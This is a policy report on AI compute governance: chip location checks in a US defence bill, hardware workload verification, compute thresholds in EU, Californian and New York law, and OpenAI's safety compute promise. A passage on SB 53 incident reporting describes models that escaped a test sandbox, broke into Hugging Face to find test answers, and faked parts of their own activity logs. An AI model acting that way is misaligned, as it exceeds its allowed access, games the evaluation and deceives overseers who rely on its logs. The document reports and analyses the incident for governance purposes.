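Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, which makes it a good way to pass bills that might otherwise wait. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support in early December for adding the chip measures. A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December. It takes language from the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

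Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote within days. The Senate would then have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it. The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and write a licence requirement for remote access into law. If it becomes law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, the first checks could come as late as December 2027.

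### How delay reveals distance

Satellite positioning does not work well for locating chips, because the signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a long random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the matching public key. Only that chip holds the secret key, and nobody could have prepared the reply in advance because the number was new. The message must therefore have travelled to the chip and back, and no signal travels faster than light:

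maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. Only the larger figure is a safe limit, because a radio link can carry signals at nearly full speed. In practice the chip is usually much closer than either limit, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

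Suppose a licence allows a chip to be used in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal would take at least 17 milliseconds to travel there and back at the speed of light, or 26 through fibre. If the chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen.

Hanoi is a harder case because it is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would have to receive a chip's reply in less than a millisecond to prove that the chip is not across the border. That includes the time the chip takes to sign the reply, and every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance the chip could be from the server. The method therefore works best when the servers are close to the data centres and far from the places to be ruled out.

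Cheating is difficult because a smuggler can delay a signal but cannot speed it up. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) notes that added delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which attracts suspicion. That answers part of the criticism in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which warns that users could fool location checks with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. Those tricks work against a check that relies on an internet address, but a detour through a proxy slows the reply. The method assumes that the secret key never leaves the chip, so its security depends on how well the chip resists tampering.

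A missing reply is harder to interpret. CSIS points out that some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A chip that doesn't reply may be in Shenzhen, but it could also be in a warehouse or behind a firewall. BIS would still have to investigate, though a list of these chips would help its few officers decide where to look.

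A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, so remote access needs its own rules. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The Blackwell chips that INF Tech arranged to use in Jakarta would have passed a location check, because they were in the data centre where they were supposed to be.

### Tests on H100s and Nvidia's own service

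The check needs no new hardware on recent Nvidia chips, which can already prove their identity with a cryptographic signature. IAPS designed a version for existing chips, which its *Compute Policy* calls "reasonably tamper-proof". Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s that used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Dorsey says the method can identify the country a chip is in. Neither Transformer nor Dorsey gives a measured error in kilometres, and locating chips whose owners cooperate is easier than locating chips held by a determined smuggler in a border region.

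IAPS estimates that the necessary firmware update would cost less than $1 million, and that a global network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At $30,000 a chip, even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H200s. Renting existing cloud servers could reduce the network's cost. These estimates exclude the costs of staff to investigate failed checks and of audits and paperwork for exporters.

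In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers track the performance of their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Customers choose whether to use it, so it can help an honest company find missing equipment but does little to stop a buyer who intends to smuggle chips. Nvidia has not explained whether the service could prevent smuggling.

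A trial in a high-risk country would provide better evidence than either. In an October letter, Senator Cotton's office (2025) urged the Commerce Department to work with willing companies on software and firmware checks for chips going to Malaysia, and suggested faster customs clearance as a reward. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had already called on the government to "explore" location verification.

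### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, has opposed the bill. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 it called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

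Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. Foster recalled that during technical discussions the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

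The H100 demonstration supports Foster's recollection, which would be weak evidence alone because he wants the bill to pass. There is now little doubt that a basic check is feasible. It is less clear how reliably the check would work across hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them behind firewalls, so the association has a reasonable case for more testing.

CSIS argued that six months was far too short because major changes to a chip take two or three years to design and validate, but that argument has weakened. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replies that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already built into its processors. By one IAPS estimate, the work could take as little as six months. Congress has since moved the deadline to a year, and the June amendment does not order Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location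 checks.

A stronger objection is commercial, since foreign customers may not want chips that report to a system created by American law, whatever the technical details. CSIS compares the bill with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency backed and whose keys the government could obtain. Foreign companies responded by marketing alternatives without such access. More recently, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worry that the United States could control it through its software.

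Buyers of AI chips currently have fewer alternatives than buyers of fighter jets. Huawei cannot make enough chips for the Chinese market, and few other companies sell anything comparable to Nvidia's best products. If that changes, the risk of losing customers will grow, so the June amendment has Commerce assess foreign competitors every year.

### Privacy and the fear of remote shut-off

A delay-based check reveals little about a chip's owner, because the server learns only that a particular chip is within a certain distance and receives none of the data on it. The records kept alongside the checks are more sensitive. The June amendment would let Commerce keep a register of every exported chip, with its location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. The register would help investigators, but a foreign intelligence service that obtained it could use it to locate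 AI data centres around the world. CSIS adds that any channel through which a chip "calls home" gives attackers another possible way in.

Many foreign buyers fear remote shut-off more than tracking. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing claims from American experts that someone could track or disable the chips remotely. Nvidia denied this, said its chips had no kill switches and argued that building them in would be a bad idea. A location check does not need a kill switch, because the landmark server only sends the chip a request, and the chip keeps working whether or not it responds.

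The bill has moved away from shut-off mechanisms. The 2025 version required Commerce to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function. The June 2026 amendment drops that item and provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. However, the clause does not forbid Commerce from using its other powers to require them.

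Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Whoever issues licences could then stop a foreign customer's work by refusing to renew one. Foreign governments are likely to judge the Chip Security Act and Foster's plan together, even though passing the Act would not commit Congress to the plan.

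### Showing what a chip has computed

Under the 2025 version, Commerce would also have studied "workload verification", or ways to check what a chip computes. The June amendment omits this study. Researchers have worked on workload verification for years because a limit on large training runs would be hard to enforce if inspectors knew only where the chips were.

Yonadav Shavit set out the best-known scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the scheme, a chip's firmware would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would later select chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask which declared run each came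 from.

To check that the developer had not invented its record of the training run, trusted computers would load one of the intermediate copies of the model, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next copy. If enough stretches matched, inspectors could accept the record and work out how much compute the run had used. They would not need to repeat the whole run, and the developer would not have to publish its data or weights.

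Random selection keeps the number of inspections small. Suppose a secret run used 5 per cent of a company's chips and left a fingerprint on each of them. An inspector who examined 60 chips at random would miss the run with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. That probability is nearly the same whether the company has 20,000 chips or 2 million.

The calculation fails if the company has chips that the inspectors do not know about, so Shavit's scheme also requires a reliable record of who owns which chips. Rehman wants the Chip Security Act's optional register to be compulsory so that a future treaty could rely on it for this record. Some other parts of the scheme exist, including firmware that only its maker can change, and researchers have tested ways to check training records in small-scale experiments. But chips do not always round numbers the same way, so repeating part of a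 training run reproduces the original result only approximately. Researchers have not yet shown that a developer would be unable to exploit the difference at frontier scale.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design by Petrie and colleagues, would use hardware to do an inspector's work. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor every instruction and data transfer. It could count the chip's operations without double-counting and enforce a limit on a training run. Open-source designs already exist for the security component. But as Ansari notes, the single enclosure is a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the monitoring would slow the chip.

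A separate proposal by Petrie would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip itself. Each would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and would block essential circuits when the allowance ran out. The chip would then need a new licence to continue, which makes the proposal very close to the remote shut-off that foreign buyers fear. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

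A cheaper option is to use the H100's existing counters, which track operations, memory use and power. They could show roughly how heavily a cooperative company had used its chips, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner who controls the firmware may be able to tamper with them.

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 such mechanisms, which vary widely in how ready they are for use. It rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now and identity checks on large customers as achievable with ordinary engineering. Counting operations securely on the chip still needs research and development. If chip companies began work at the end of 2026, reliable meters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, according to the timelines Ansari cites.

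A perfect meter could show that a developer stayed below a compute limit or declared all its large runs, but someone would still have to test the model to find out whether it was dangerous.

Ansari argues that the hardware has to make tampering visible, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals do on nuclear equipment, but does not have to withstand every attack by a government with unlimited time and money. Making tampering visible is an easier engineering problem, but it requires inspectors who can look at the hardware and a government or treaty body prepared to act when they find tampering.

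## Compute thresholds in European, Californian and New York law

Three laws impose duties on AI developers according to how much computation they use in training. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in both California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). None of the laws limits the size of a training run, but a developer that crosses the threshold must publish certain documents, report certain accidents and, in most cases, assess its model for severe risks. Regulators depend on the developer's own figure for its compute.

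The Llama 3 run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold but only 38 per cent of the American one. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, exceeds both. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers above 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. It is harder to estimate how many models exceed 10²⁶ now, because few companies publish their training compute. The five developers with the most compute have probably all trained one. Even SpaceXAI, which has the least compute of the five, had enough chips at the end of 2025 to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in five days at Llama 3's efficiency. DeepSeek's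 2,048 H800s would need almost four years at the same efficiency.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new oversight office |
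| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The European AI Act

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Each company must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds,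 such as how many businesses use it.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluation of the model. If the risk is serious enough, the Commission can make the company restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, a power that neither the Californian nor the New York law gives anyone.

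Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3, into compliance.

The Commission can change the threshold, but Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so. One study that Ansari cites recommends raising it to 10²⁶, which would take Llama 3 out of the category, and reviewing it periodically. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act left the threshold unchanged.

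### California's SB 53

California applies a compute test and a revenue test. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its attempts at tasks. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue, including that of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

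Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

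Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The company must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. But an analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures. A company could therefore comply with a framework that allows a great deal of risk.

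Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. A company with little revenue and a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations must still report incidents and avoid false statements, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models distilled from frontier models, meaning smaller models trained to imitate them, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the rewrite replaced a test based on compute spending with the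 $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of California's definitions and duties. It sets a shorter deadline for incident reports: 72 hours from when the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

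New York's law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and funds it through fees on large developers. These companies may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names their main owners. This resembles a licence, but the text of the law gives the office no power to refuse a complete filing on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office can write new rules, including further reporting requirements, so New York could tighten its regulation without another vote in the legislature.

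### What the laws add to a promise

Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before any law required it. The two state laws prohibit large developers from breaking their own frameworks or misleading the public about following them, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A developer can still lawfully drop a safeguard by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

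A dispute in February 2026 showed that enforcing SB 53 can depend on how a court interprets a company's own framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by omitting safeguards that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods.

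The state fines are also small. A fine of $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. But a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million under the European Act, which is enough to affect its decision about releasing a model.

The first serious test of the incident reports came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news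 site, and some faked parts of their own activity logs.

At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident require physical injury, death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED treats that exception as decisive, but it may not apply, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, not fake logs. Deception also counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which gives a company another reason not to report. The European code is broader on this point and gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

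*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risk while the state verifies their claims. The state has few ways to do so. SB 53 does not require outside audits, and the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying. The outside researchers who investigated the attack relied on OpenAI for access and agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, but CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes claims about unsafe testing and obstructed subpoenas and does not mention SB 53.

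The attack led OpenAI to ask California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revives parts of SB 1047, the tougher bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. The Department of Technology must also recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them.

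Whistleblowers matter more under SB 53 because the law provides for no inspectors. It bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass its reports to their directors every quarter.

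California's SB 53 gives whistleblower protection only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer on the training team who reports a violation of SB 53 can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 does not protect the engineer for reporting conduct that is dangerous but legal. New York's final law has no whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Since August 2026, a general EU directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, whatever their role in the company.

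### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can displace state laws on AI by passing a federal one. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) presents SB 53 as partly a response to the lack of federal standards.

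President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. As the National Law Review points out, an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

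The states have prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and both states can accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard instead of reports made under their own rules. New York limited its Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which may help it survive a claim that it regulates business elsewhere. Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive AI law in September 2026. Some California Democrats in Congress who opposed SB 1047 still prefer federal rules, so support for overriding state laws does not come only from opponents of regulation.

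### Is training compute a good measure of risk?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argue for using compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination. They do not think that compute alone should determine what precautions a company takes. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Measuring compute costs little, and a high threshold excludes universities and small companies. Belfield adds that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, when someone may already be able to steal it. A compute threshold can alert a regulator earlier.

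Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, released the year before, though it used about a fifth of the training compute (7 × 10²³ against 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Hooker also points to improvements made after training, such as giving a model tools or more time to reason, and argues that governments never properly justified the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

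Reinforcement learning has since made training compute harder, but not impossible, to count. By the usual formula, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. During reinforcement learning, each token takes about 2N operations to generate and 6N to learn from, where N is the number of active parameters. If the model generates 2 trillion tokens and learns from all of them, this stage adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The European and American laws all count this stage, but a developer may not know in advance how long it will continue, so the total is less predictable than Heim and Koessler assumed.

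Inference is a more serious problem because the thresholds don't count the compute it uses. A company can run the same model for a minute or a week, as one copy or as the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face, and this may greatly change what the model can achieve without changing its training compute. SB 53's duty to assess internal use addresses part of this problem, but only for models already above the threshold.

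Distillation leaves a wider gap. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and a student model with 20 billion parameters trains on them. Generating the tokens takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴, so the student stays well below every threshold even when both are counted. The Commission's guidelines count computation used to generate training data. SB 53 does not mention it, and New York deleted its clause on distilled models.

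Better algorithms have a similar effect over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, less than half the European threshold. A fixed threshold therefore misses smaller models that have caught up with the old frontier. Because the largest training runs keep growing, it also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier.

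Hooker was therefore right that training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. It still works reasonably well for the narrower purpose that Heim and Koessler proposed, because the first model to reach a new level of ability has usually needed a very large training run. A threshold that moves with the frontier would serve that purpose better. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would add only 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer might not know whether the rule applied, since rivals keep their compute totals secret.

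### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying the rules to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, for instance $1 billion a year. Many of the risks come from how a company guards weights, runs experiments and uses unreleased systems for its own research, across all its models. Supervising the company would cover these activities whether or not a particular model crossed a compute threshold. It would also remove the incentive to keep a model just below the threshold or to argue about which operations count toward it.

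The California and New York laws base their heaviest duties on a company's size, which they measure by revenue. But a well-funded laboratory may have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold, it would not need to publish a safety framework in either state until its revenue passed $500 million. A test based on spending would cover it much sooner.

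Under a spending test, regulators would have to decide what counts as AI research at a company like Amazon, and a large company might face supervision for work that poses little danger. The test would also miss a small team that distils a capable model cheaply or adapts one whose weights are public. Rules for companies would therefore still need a way to cover a particular model when tests show that it is dangerous, as the European Commission can already do by designating a model below the EU's compute threshold.

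## OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its compute for safety research

The European, Californian and New York laws do not require a developer to spend any particular share of its compute on safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it dissolved the team leading that research, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received close to that share.

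### The promise and its wording

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI's existing methods relied on human supervision, which Sutskever and Leike expected to fail once models became too capable for people to judge. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on "vast amounts of compute" to align still more capable systems. They hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years.

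A new team, Superalignment, would lead the work. OpenAI began the announcement by saying it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the 20 per cent would be used "over the next four years" for superintelligence alignment in general, and that it expected "many teams to contribute". Leike commented at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The announcement did not specify whether the team would control the compute or how much would be provided in any one year.

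### Refused requests and the end of the team

OpenAI allocated its compute through a quarterly budget, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. Half a dozen anonymous sources in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) said that the Superalignment team's budget never came near 20 per cent and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. In an earlier account carried by OODA Loop, a member of the team said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

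Five sources said the compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members, and moved its work into other research, as Goldman (2024) reported. More safety researchers left over the following months, including the cofounder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left.

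Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by promising rigorous testing of models under development, with less emphasis on theoretical work about future ones. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment on the compute. That summer, five U.S. senators sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it would honour the 20 per cent, and requested the actual percentage only if the answer was no. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), and added that the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company. Altman then posted that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts company-wide (reproduced by NDTV). Neither Kwon nor Altman said how much of the compute OpenAI had used so far.

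The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI reserved the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts ordinary product safety towards the 20 per cent, it is meeting a weaker commitment than the one it made.

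### What a fifth was worth

Let C be the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This comparison assumes that C equals one year's use at that time and that OpenAI's yearly use triples each year, from C in the first year to 27C in the fourth. A fifth of C spread evenly over four years is 0.05C a year. The table compares three ways to read the promise. The percentages are shares of OpenAI's total use in the same period.

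| Year after the promise | OpenAI's total use | A fifth of C over four years | A fifth of C every year | A fifth of all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | 0.05C (5%) | 0.2C (20%) | 0.2C (20%) |
| Second | 3C | 0.05C (1.7%) | 0.2C (6.7%) | 0.6C (20%) |
| Third | 9C | 0.05C (0.6%) | 0.2C (2.2%) | 1.8C (20%) |
| Fourth | 27C | 0.05C (0.2%) | 0.2C (0.7%) | 5.4C (20%) |
| Total | 40C | 0.2C (0.5%) | 0.8C (2%) | 8C (20%) |

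Safety research would receive 0.2C in total under the most literal reading of the promise, and forty times as much under the most generous. Altman's 2024 post left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily think he meant the generous version.

Tripling is a reasonable assumption because OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled each year, according to Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A dollar also buys more computing power each year, so use has probably grown faster than spending. If use only doubled each year, it would reach 8C in the fourth year, and 0.05C would be about 0.6 per cent of it. The assumption about C is the weakest, because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. That would make the promise larger, but outsiders do not know by how much.

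According to Tech Brew, a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation found that the team received only 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. In the first year that would be 0.01C to 0.02C, less than half of what the team would get under even the literal reading if the compute were spread evenly. But OpenAI never promised to spread it evenly, and one of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether it might get 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

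The fourth year ends in July 2027. On the assumptions in the table, OpenAI could still keep its literal promise by supplying the whole 0.2C in that year, which would take 0.7 per cent of the year's compute. It clearly did not give the team what the announcement had led people to expect, but nobody outside the company can show that it has broken the literal promise.

### Who divides the compute

Inside an AI company, safety research competes for chips with products and new models. Products bring in revenue immediately, while better models promise more revenue later and help the company keep up with its rivals. Safety research seldom does any of this directly, so without a protected share of compute it depends on the support of senior executives. Kahn's sources said that at OpenAI, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the Superalignment team when its requests for compute had been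 turned down, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

The cloud companies that supply the chips usually can't distinguish safety experiments from other experiments. OpenAI's staff can, but in 2024 they had good reason to keep quiet, because under the company's exit agreements, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised OpenAI. Altman said the company had never enforced the clause and would fix it.

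A United Nations (2025) advisory brief on verifying frontier AI lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon, through audits, software records or hardware. The split between safety and capabilities research is harder to verify, because both involve training and inference, so an inspector has to understand what an experiment is for.

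### What companies disclosed in 2026

Anthropic published a partial breakdown of its compute use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that about 6 per cent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July. For research that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12 per cent. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities, and compute for classifiers that screen for misuse.

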